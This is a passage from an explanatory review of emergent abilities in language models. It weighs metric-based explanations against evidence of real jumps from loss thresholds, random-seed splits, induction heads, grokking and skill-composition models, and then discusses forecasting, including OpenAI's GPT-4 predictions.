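Wei also points to three tasks on which scores rose sharply at the same model size under every metric that BIG-bench provides, including some that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this well. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words in an answer with a reference text, and simulations show that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU multiplies its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero however many single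 words match. A metric can therefore exaggerate a jump even if it gives partial credit. The kink in the loss is better evidence for Wei because it does not depend on this kind of scoring rule.

Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, objected similarly in Quanta Magazine that jumps remain even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. Later experiments have found more such jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* states that the underlying metrics follow a smooth, predictable power law. That claim is too strong, given the kink that Wei found.

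Some critics had blamed the apparent jumps on the logarithmic scale of the horizontal axis, so Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear scale. The rise at 13 billion parameters was still visible. He also cites tasks on which models get worse over several sizes before they suddenly improve. The formula cannot produce such a curve from steady progress, because p^L always rises when p rises.

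Finally, Wei distinguishes finding a smooth curve after the fact from using one to predict a jump. He says a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict exact-match scores in larger models, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence of one that did. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in this sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell which metrics will show a jump or when.

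In principle, one could do this with their formula by measuring p in small models, extending the curve to a larger one and raising the result to the power L. This works only if p keeps following the same curve and the substitute metric is closely related to the score that matters. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how the second condition can fail. On a word-unscrambling task, edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, even though exact match showed a jump. Edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match.

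Wei was therefore right about the state of the evidence in 2023, although Hu and colleagues reported some successful predictions later that year. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues accept that researchers can predict pretraining loss well, and ask why specific abilities have been so much harder to predict.

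## Sudden changes that remain under continuous metrics

A jump that comes only from the metric should disappear under a continuous one. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a jump in a continuous score as evidence of an abrupt change in the models. Some sharp changes do remain under a continuous metric, and they are of more than one kind.

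### Discontinuity, steep rise and chance event

A discontinuity is a gap in performance that stays the same size however close in scale the tested models are. A steep rise passes through every level in between. A chance event is a difference between training runs caused by the random seed, so it can occur between two models of the same size.

A steep rise can look like a discontinuity if nobody tests models at the scales in between. Suppose accuracy on long sums follows the curve σ(10(x − 22)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1 and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A model with x = 21.5 scores under 1 per cent, and one with ten times the compute scores over 99 per cent. Models at x = 21.9, 22 and 22.1 would score 27, 50 and 73 per cent.

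| Kind of change | Effect of testing more sizes in between | Effect of repeating the training at one size |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | The gap remains | Runs mostly agree |
| Steep rise | Intermediate scores fill the gap | Runs mostly agree |
| Chance event | High and low scores alternate | Runs split into high and low scorers |

No experiment can prove a discontinuity, because a steep enough continuous curve could connect the results at any two model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a claim of emergence by using other metrics, subsets of the questions and other prompts, and by searching for the mechanism. Those checks would miss a jump that arose by chance, which can be detected only by repeating the training.

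### Models compared at equal loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model did about as well as a large model with the same loss, although the small model had to train longer to reach it.

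Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the GSM8K maths problems and a Chinese translation of those problems. Every model stayed at chance on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues find it surprising that four different tasks share a threshold, though the four are two kinds of task, each in two languages. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain MMLU's threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder.

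The paper then rescores MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the models assigned to the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been improving before that, but it was still no better than the guessing baseline of 0.75. The models therefore weren't getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones while accuracy was flat, which is strong evidence against the metric explanation for these two tests. The paper gives no such check for the maths problems. These take several steps and are marked only on the final answer, so exact match could still explain their flat stretch.

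Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below 2.2. The rise starts suddenly at this threshold but is continuous. The evidence for the threshold also comes from only one set of models. They found that scores followed loss in the LLaMA and Pythia families too, but the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints were not available.

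Du and colleagues propose to redefine emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If guessing counts as zero, performance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. This covers a bend, if f starts from zero at η, as well as a jump, if it starts higher. It also lets an ability emerge within a single training run, since the loss falls as training goes on.

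### Why a loss threshold does not give a model size

A model's loss depends on its training data as well as its size. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, some with 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed near chance on the four threshold tasks. The model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than chance after training on far more text, so an ability that seems to need a certain size may only need a longer training run. Training compute alone didn't predict scores on most tasks either, because models of different sizes followed different curves of score against compute.

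If the number of training tokens is fixed, the loss follows

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and N₀, α and L_∞ are constants. The loss falls below η when

N > N₀ (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

The required size depends on the amount of data. With too little data, no model could reach a loss as low as η, however large it was.

A small error in the threshold also produces a large error in the predicted size. If α were 0.1, overestimating η − L_∞ by 10 per cent would make the predicted size too small by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Nobody can estimate η from models whose loss is still above it, because they all score at chance.

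The 2.2 figure doesn't carry over to other models, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Loss per token depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. Even within one model, the average loss doesn't show when each ability develops. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. The model improved on different points of grammar at different times, while its training loss fell smoothly throughout.

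### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also conceal changes on individual questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo tested 56 models from 19 families on six multiple-choice tasks with reported emergence. They scored each question as

−(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the total for all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores −0.56. For each task, they chose by eye the compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply. This was about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for MMLU and 6 × 10^22 for a BIG-bench arithmetic test. They then used the models below that threshold to sort the questions by difficulty.

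Performance on hard questions first got worse with scale and then improved. Performance on easy questions improved, got worse and improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed. Performance on easy questions began to improve again at about the threshold, and the average rose quickly once performance on both groups was improving.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models assigned an average probability of 18 per cent to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29 per cent to the reverse, which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned the topic but doesn't process the negation does worse than random guessing. For easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized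 models overfit, learning accidental details of their training data, and that performance recovers in larger ones. This explanation is less convincing because, as Du and colleagues note, language models usually underfit during pretraining.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions could also have produced some of the pattern. Suppose small models favour option A whatever the question. Questions whose answer is A will then look easy and the rest will look hard, even if they are equally difficult. When the average is near chance, a group that scores above chance must be balanced by others that score below it. Wu and Lo found no opposite trends on three tasks where performance improves steadily, but guessing probably matters less on those tasks. This problem doesn't affect the rise above the threshold, because Wu and Lo didn't use the larger models to sort the questions.

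That rise remained sharp under their continuous metric for MMLU and arithmetic, but not for a test of Persian reading. When they instead used the raw probability of the correct answer, without dividing by the total for the listed options, MMLU still rose sharply but arithmetic improved without a sharp increase. The raw probability also improves when a model merely learns to give one of the listed answers. The share p measures only the choice between those answers, and it tracked accuracy more closely. In arithmetic, the models' ability to pick the correct answer from the list therefore rose steeply, while their probability of writing it rose more gradually.

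With so many models on the curve, the MMLU result looks like a steep rise rather than a discontinuity. Some of the steepness may come from comparing model families with different training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU scores were much more predictable from compute after adjusting for training on the test task.

### Identical runs with different results

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training sums used numbers with up to 35 digits, and the test sums used 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the researchers marked each digit's position and had the models write the answer backwards, so the models could compute each carry before using it.

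At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that added the longer numbers well and those that mostly failed, although they all had the same design and kind of training data. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. If a share q of runs succeed with score s and the rest fail with score f, the average is

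qs + (1 − q)f

The table uses invented figures, with s = 90 per cent and f = 2 per cent.

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Medium | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Large | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No model scores near 37 or 55 per cent. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 29 per cent chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, and might conclude that the ability requires a large model. Another researcher could get a success at the medium size and put the threshold there.

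Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The runs still formed two groups, so exact match did not create them. A sudden improvement between two models can therefore be real, in that one has learned to add longer numbers and the other hasn't, and still be due to chance.

There may also be a discontinuity at a smaller size than the one where most runs succeed. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in the other. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text.) Zhao and colleagues take these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. But if 1 per cent of runs succeeded at a given size, all 200 would still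 fail about 13 per cent of the time, so a small chance of success could have gone unnoticed. A counting task gives better evidence for a real minimum, because one-layer models never managed sequences longer than their training examples, however wide the layer.

On the counting task, average accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve as four-layer models got wider. It fell at first because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. This may explain some other cases in which larger models do worse, though nobody has trained enough large models to check.

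For larger models, repeated training from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, and the split was statistically significant under a continuous loss. Some copies scored near zero because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored 25 per cent or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

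This experiment mostly tests whether a model relearns the answer format, since the extra training was too limited to restore the original MMLU scores. The copies also shared most of their pretrained weights, so they were not independent runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* avoided that problem by using ten separately trained copies of each of five small Pythia models, and its results agree with the experiment's. On a repetition task, some copies of the smaller models never succeeded, while all copies of the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did.

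A larger model can also become more consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted either of two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other moves the first auxiliary. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

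These results limit what Du and colleagues' loss threshold can predict. Across the Qwen copies, ordinary language-modelling loss formed a single smooth cluster, while performance on MMLU fell into separate groups. So two models with similar overall loss near a threshold can differ in whether they have an ability. Du and colleagues trained only one model at each of their three main sizes, so their experiment could not have revealed this split.

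### A sudden change in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change while training a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At regular intervals, they had it generate text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Between about steps 230 and 250, several measures shifted together while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

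Hong and Hong argue that the metric objection doesn't apply because their measures are continuous. But their measures all depend on whether a whole word is correct, which is an exact-match test. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, raising the chance of each correct character from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance of completing a three-letter word from about 13 per cent to 51 per cent. Longer words can therefore appear quickly even if the model improves steadily.

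Their main statistical measure has a similar weakness. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated

D = variance of the count / average count

If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the average is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so D = 1 − q. For incorrect words, D = q. As q rises, D falls from near 1 for correct words and rises towards 1 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong interpreted this reversal in their results as a sign that the model had reorganised how it forms words, but any model that gradually writes more correct words would show it. The agreement between their measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the calculation doesn't explain a brief disturbance in D that they report around step 240.

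The change appeared in all five runs at about the same time, so it was probably not due to chance. The word-length curve rises steeply in an S-shape, passing through intermediate values. To test for a true phase transition, researchers would have to check whether the change gets sharper in larger models, as it would in a physical system with more particles. Hong and Hong trained only one size of model and left that test to future work.

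## How a network could acquire an ability suddenly

Testing a model's answers can show that an ability appeared suddenly, but not what changed inside the network. To find that out, researchers save copies of a network throughout training and examine each copy's weights and internal activity. They mostly use networks far smaller than GPT-3, because the work requires many saved copies, repeated training runs and often full control of the training data.

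### Induction heads

The best-known example concerns in-context learning. Suppose a story mentions a character called Zorlan, a name that the model splits into the tokens "Zor" and "lan". The next time "Zor" appears, a good model should predict "lan", even if the name was never in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads that does this. At each position in the text, an attention head spreads weights over the current and earlier positions, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The circuit works in three steps:

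1. When the name first appears, a head in an earlier layer copies information from "Zor" to the next position. The position of "lan" now also holds a record of the token before it.
2. When "Zor" appears again, a head in a later layer, the induction head, puts most of its weight on positions whose record matches "Zor". Here that is the position of "lan".
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token at that position, so the model predicts "lan".

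These steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the circuit generalises beyond the training examples.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the extra context multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the passage.

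To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the network's design. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form the circuit, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. They therefore let each head directly mix information about the previous token into every position. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

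The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 saved copies of each. They acknowledge that some other change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. The circuit may also form less abruptly than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed this behaviour gradually and together produced the sharp change.

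### Grokking

A network can also master its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalisation its name. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

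Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113. In this arithmetic 100 + 20 = 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. By analysing the weights, they found that the trained network adds by rotation. It represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the angles for a and b with the identity

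cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, which all peak together only at the right answer. Removing any of the five made the network worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

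Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method the network ended up using, they could look for it in copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the five rotations in the network's output. They also measured the loss on the training sums when they removed only those rotations, which shows how much the network still relied on memorised answers. Training went through three phases, measured in epochs (passes through the training data).

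| Epochs | Change inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method develops alongside the memorised answers | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

The method developed gradually over about 8,000 epochs before it showed in the scores on new sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar technique. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example, so it can't be the whole explanation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same task in two-layer networks and explains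 how the rotations form by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, a term that usually means that weights with lucky starting values come to dominate.

The long delay depends on having little data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough sums, the losses on training sums and new sums fell together, though still sharply. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic, so the training set-up matters as well as the task. Language models train on far more data and usually repeat it far fewer times. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

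### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

If networks learn abilities suddenly, one might expect the overall loss to fall in steps, but it falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation based on three assumptions:

- Predicting text depends on many separate skills and facts, each of which a network either has or lacks.
- Networks learn the most useful ones first.
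- Usefulness follows a power law: the k-th skill helps with a share p_k of tokens, where p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The part above a is roughly proportional to n^−α, which gives a smooth power law.

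For example, let α = 1, b = 3 and a = 1. The first skill then helps with 61 per cent of tokens, the second with 15 per cent and the tenth with 0.6 per cent.

| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.07 |

After the first few skills, each doubling of the number of skills learned roughly halves the amount by which the average loss exceeds 1. Suppose the tenth skill is addition. When the network learns it, the loss on sums drops from 3 to 1, but the average loss falls only from 1.128 to 1.116. Real networks improve much more slowly than this example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in the Pythia language models, and at that rate halving the loss above its floor would take about 4,000 times as many skills.

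The model also predicts that skills appear suddenly as network size increases. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a larger network has room for more of them, and each skill appears at the size where it first fits.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, both during training and as the researchers increased network width, while the average loss fell smoothly. The explanation can therefore hold in at least this setting, but the researchers had designed the subtasks and their frequencies to fit it.

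The evidence from language models is less clear. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They concede that assuming gradual learning throughout might be simpler, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size. They also tried to identify skills by grouping tokens that affected the weights in similar ways. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty of at least 0.2 makes this a weak test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model usually predicts slower improvement over training steps than researchers observe.

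### Carrying the one

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden jumps in three-digit addition. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters and followed its loss on each digit of the answers to 1,250 sums. When they grouped digits whose loss fell similarly, the groups largely matched positions, such as units or thousands. The grouping didn't separate the digits that need a carry from those that don't. At most 51 per cent of the digits in any group needed one, which is about what chance would give, since nearly half of the columns to the left of the units receive a carry in random sums.

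A digit's loss can hide a skill because getting the digit right takes several, such as adding the column and including the carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. For a small movement along one direction, the change in loss is approximately

(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

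and they added a correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives every digit a separate curve for each direction. When they grouped the digits by these curves, the best group consisted of 97 per cent carries. About 36 per cent of the groups showed a sudden change after the average loss had flattened out, whereas none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. The method also found groups that matched points of grammar in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

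A sudden change in one direction doesn't mean the model suddenly got better at any particular sum, because changes in other directions can make the overall change gradual. The 97 per cent figure also comes from the best of many groups. The experiment is good evidence that carrying left its own trace in the weights, but weaker evidence that the model learned to carry all at once.

### Abilities that need several skills at once

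When a task needs several independent skills at once, their success rates multiply, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about exact match. The overall success rate therefore stays low until the weakest skill improves. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* with a small image generator that drew large or small circles and triangles in red or blue. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and tested it on the other four.

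The generator first learned new combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around epoch 40. The generator had learned the shape and size early but kept drawing the triangle in red, so the product of the success rates for shape, size and colour stayed low. The average of the three rates rose much more smoothly.

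Like Wei, Okawa and colleagues prefer the all-or-nothing score, and they consider the smooth average misleading. The ability to change the colour developed late, so multiplication was not the only cause of the jump.

Okawa and colleagues add a simple formula for how long combinations take. Suppose that a network has a chance p of learning each skill at every step and never forgets one. The chance that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

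P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table uses p = 1 per cent.

| Steps | 1 skill | 3 skills | 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 24% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% | 83% |

The more skills a task needs, the longer its success rate stays near zero, but this delay grows more slowly than the number of skills. The chance of having every required skill reaches 50 per cent after about 70 steps for one skill, 270 for ten and 500 for 100. A network learning many basic skills could therefore gain a large number of combined abilities within a fairly short time. The formula assumes that all skills are equally hard and independent. Okawa and colleagues also warn against applying results from their tiny generator directly to large models.

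### Learning where to attend

The most direct evidence from language models comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The researchers compared finished Pythia models and also followed each one through training, using up to 154 saved copies. They tested four simple tasks with one prompt each: repeating a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out whether a sentence about John and Mary should end with "John" or "Mary". They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

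In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. This probability is a continuous metric on one token, so exact-match scoring over several tokens can't explain the jump. The timing of the jump varied randomly between runs of the same model size. For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise could have been fairly gradual within that gap.

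To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last copy that failed a prompt with the first that succeeded. They did this in four steps:

1. They ran the successful copy on the prompt and recorded how each attention head spread its weight over the text.
2. They ran the failing copy on the same prompt but replaced one head's attention weights with the recorded ones. Everything else in the network stayed as it was.
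3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token.
4. They replaced the attention weights of the top 16 heads together.

The final step closed most of the gap between the two copies, so the ability appeared one saved copy early. The effect depended on several heads. On the number-repeating task, for example, one head had switched from spreading its attention roughly evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another had switched to focusing on the token to be copied. The failing copy could evidently use the relevant information once its attention was directed there.

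This is stronger evidence than two changes happening at the same time, but the replacement weights came from a model that already had the answer. On a copying task, pointing at the right token nearly supplies the answer. The researchers also chose the heads using the same prompt on which they tested them. As a partial check, they compared the top heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. These overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, so some heads seem to do the same job across prompts. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different points in training, so average performance across prompts would rise more smoothly.

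The researchers then used artificial tasks to study why attention patterns are hard to learn. In one task, a one-layer transformer read 16 bits and produced 16 more, each of which depended on only three of the input bits, so the attention pattern it needed was sparse. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply as the network learned one output bit after another. During one drop they examined closely, two attention heads focused on the relevant inputs at the same moment. When the researchers added a bonus to attention on the right inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

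Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 bits, networks almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. In a second task, where each output depended on three neighbouring cells in an earlier row, networks made no progress with rows of 512 cells. With the attention bonus, they began to learn within about 100 steps.

Extra heads improved results on both artificial tasks. The researchers suggest that each head provides a separate chance of finding a useful pattern. If every head had a 5 per cent chance of finding one by a certain step, the chance that at least one head did would be 34 per cent in a model with 8 heads and 81 per cent in a model with 32. This would help explain why the larger Pythia models learned the tasks earlier and more often. But extra layers made networks worse at the 16-bit task, so size alone isn't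 enough. The study includes no language model above a billion parameters and no test of arithmetic, so it is unclear whether attention also delays harder abilities.

### Sudden in training and sudden across sizes

Most of these experiments follow one network through training, while studies of emergence at scale compare finished models of different sizes. A sudden change during training produces a jump across sizes only under certain conditions. Suppose an ability appears abruptly after 400 billion tokens in a small model, 200 billion in a medium one and 100 billion in a large one. The table shows which finished models would have the ability.

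| Training tokens for every model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | No | No | No |
| 150 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 300 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 500 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who trained every model on 150 billion tokens would classify the ability as emergent at scale, but with 500 billion they would find it at every size. If the point in training when the ability appears also varies at random, one model can have it while another of the same size does not, as Zhao and colleagues found with addition.

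Induction heads show that an ability can change suddenly during training without changing suddenly with model size. The benefit of extra context arrived suddenly during training, but it was about 0.4 in models of many sizes. GPT-3's success on tasks presented through examples, however, rose strongly with size. The two findings are compatible because the first is an average over ordinary text and the second concerns particular tasks, which may need more than induction heads.

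A jump in ability between model sizes can also occur without any sudden change during training. A small network may lack the capacity for a method that a larger one learns gradually. An ordinary one-layer transformer, for instance, can't form the induction circuit however long it trains. OpenAI's published addition scores come from finished GPT-3 models, so they don't show whether the largest one suddenly learned to add or improved throughout training.

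## Attempts to forecast when an ability will appear

A developer who knows how networks acquire abilities still has to predict what the next, larger model will be able to do. Forecasting is also the practical test of whether emergent abilities are unpredictable. If researchers can work out from small models when a larger one will gain an ability, that ability is predictable, even if it appears abruptly.

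### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, with a floor on the loss, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

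The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. This time the small models had used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It assumed that, over a group of problems,

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that a small model passes a problem 1 per cent of the time and that k is 0.25. With 1,000 times the compute, the formula gives a pass rate of 44 per cent. Someone who tried the small model only a few times would probably see a jump from nothing, yet the formula predicts it. The forecast is sensitive to k, however. A value of 0.2 gives 31 per cent and a value of 0.3 gives 56 per cent.

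OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the result for the third easiest group, where its prediction of GPT-4's performance was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI made no forecast for the hardest problems, which are the ones most like an emergent ability. The formula needs small models to pass each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the ordinary average that people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 0.1 per cent of the time, its ordinary average is 45 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 3 per cent.

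OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss is easier to predict than accuracy, so many forecasters predict the loss first and then convert it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the usual form of this two-step method. A scaling law with a floor, like the one OpenAI used, predicts the loss from compute, and a second formula converts the loss to accuracy:

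accuracy = c + a·σ(b(L − l₀))

Here L is the loss on the benchmark's own questions and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constant c is the score from guessing, l₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway to its maximum, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply accuracy rises as the loss falls.

The second step is unreliable if all the small models score near chance. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that c is 0.25 and a is 0.75, and b is −10. A small model with a loss of 1.3 would score 29 per cent if l₀ is 1.0 and 26 per cent if l₀ is 0.9, a difference that a short test could easily miss. A larger model with a loss of 0.95 would score 72 per cent if l₀ is 1.0 and 53 per cent if l₀ is 0.9.

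*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that S-shaped curves of this kind had an average error of 3.56 per cent when predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. A neural network trained to extrapolate the recorded accuracy of public models, using their losses on individual tokens as well, had an average error of 1.99 per cent. These averages can hide large errors on the few tasks where accuracy jumps.

### Counting very rare successes

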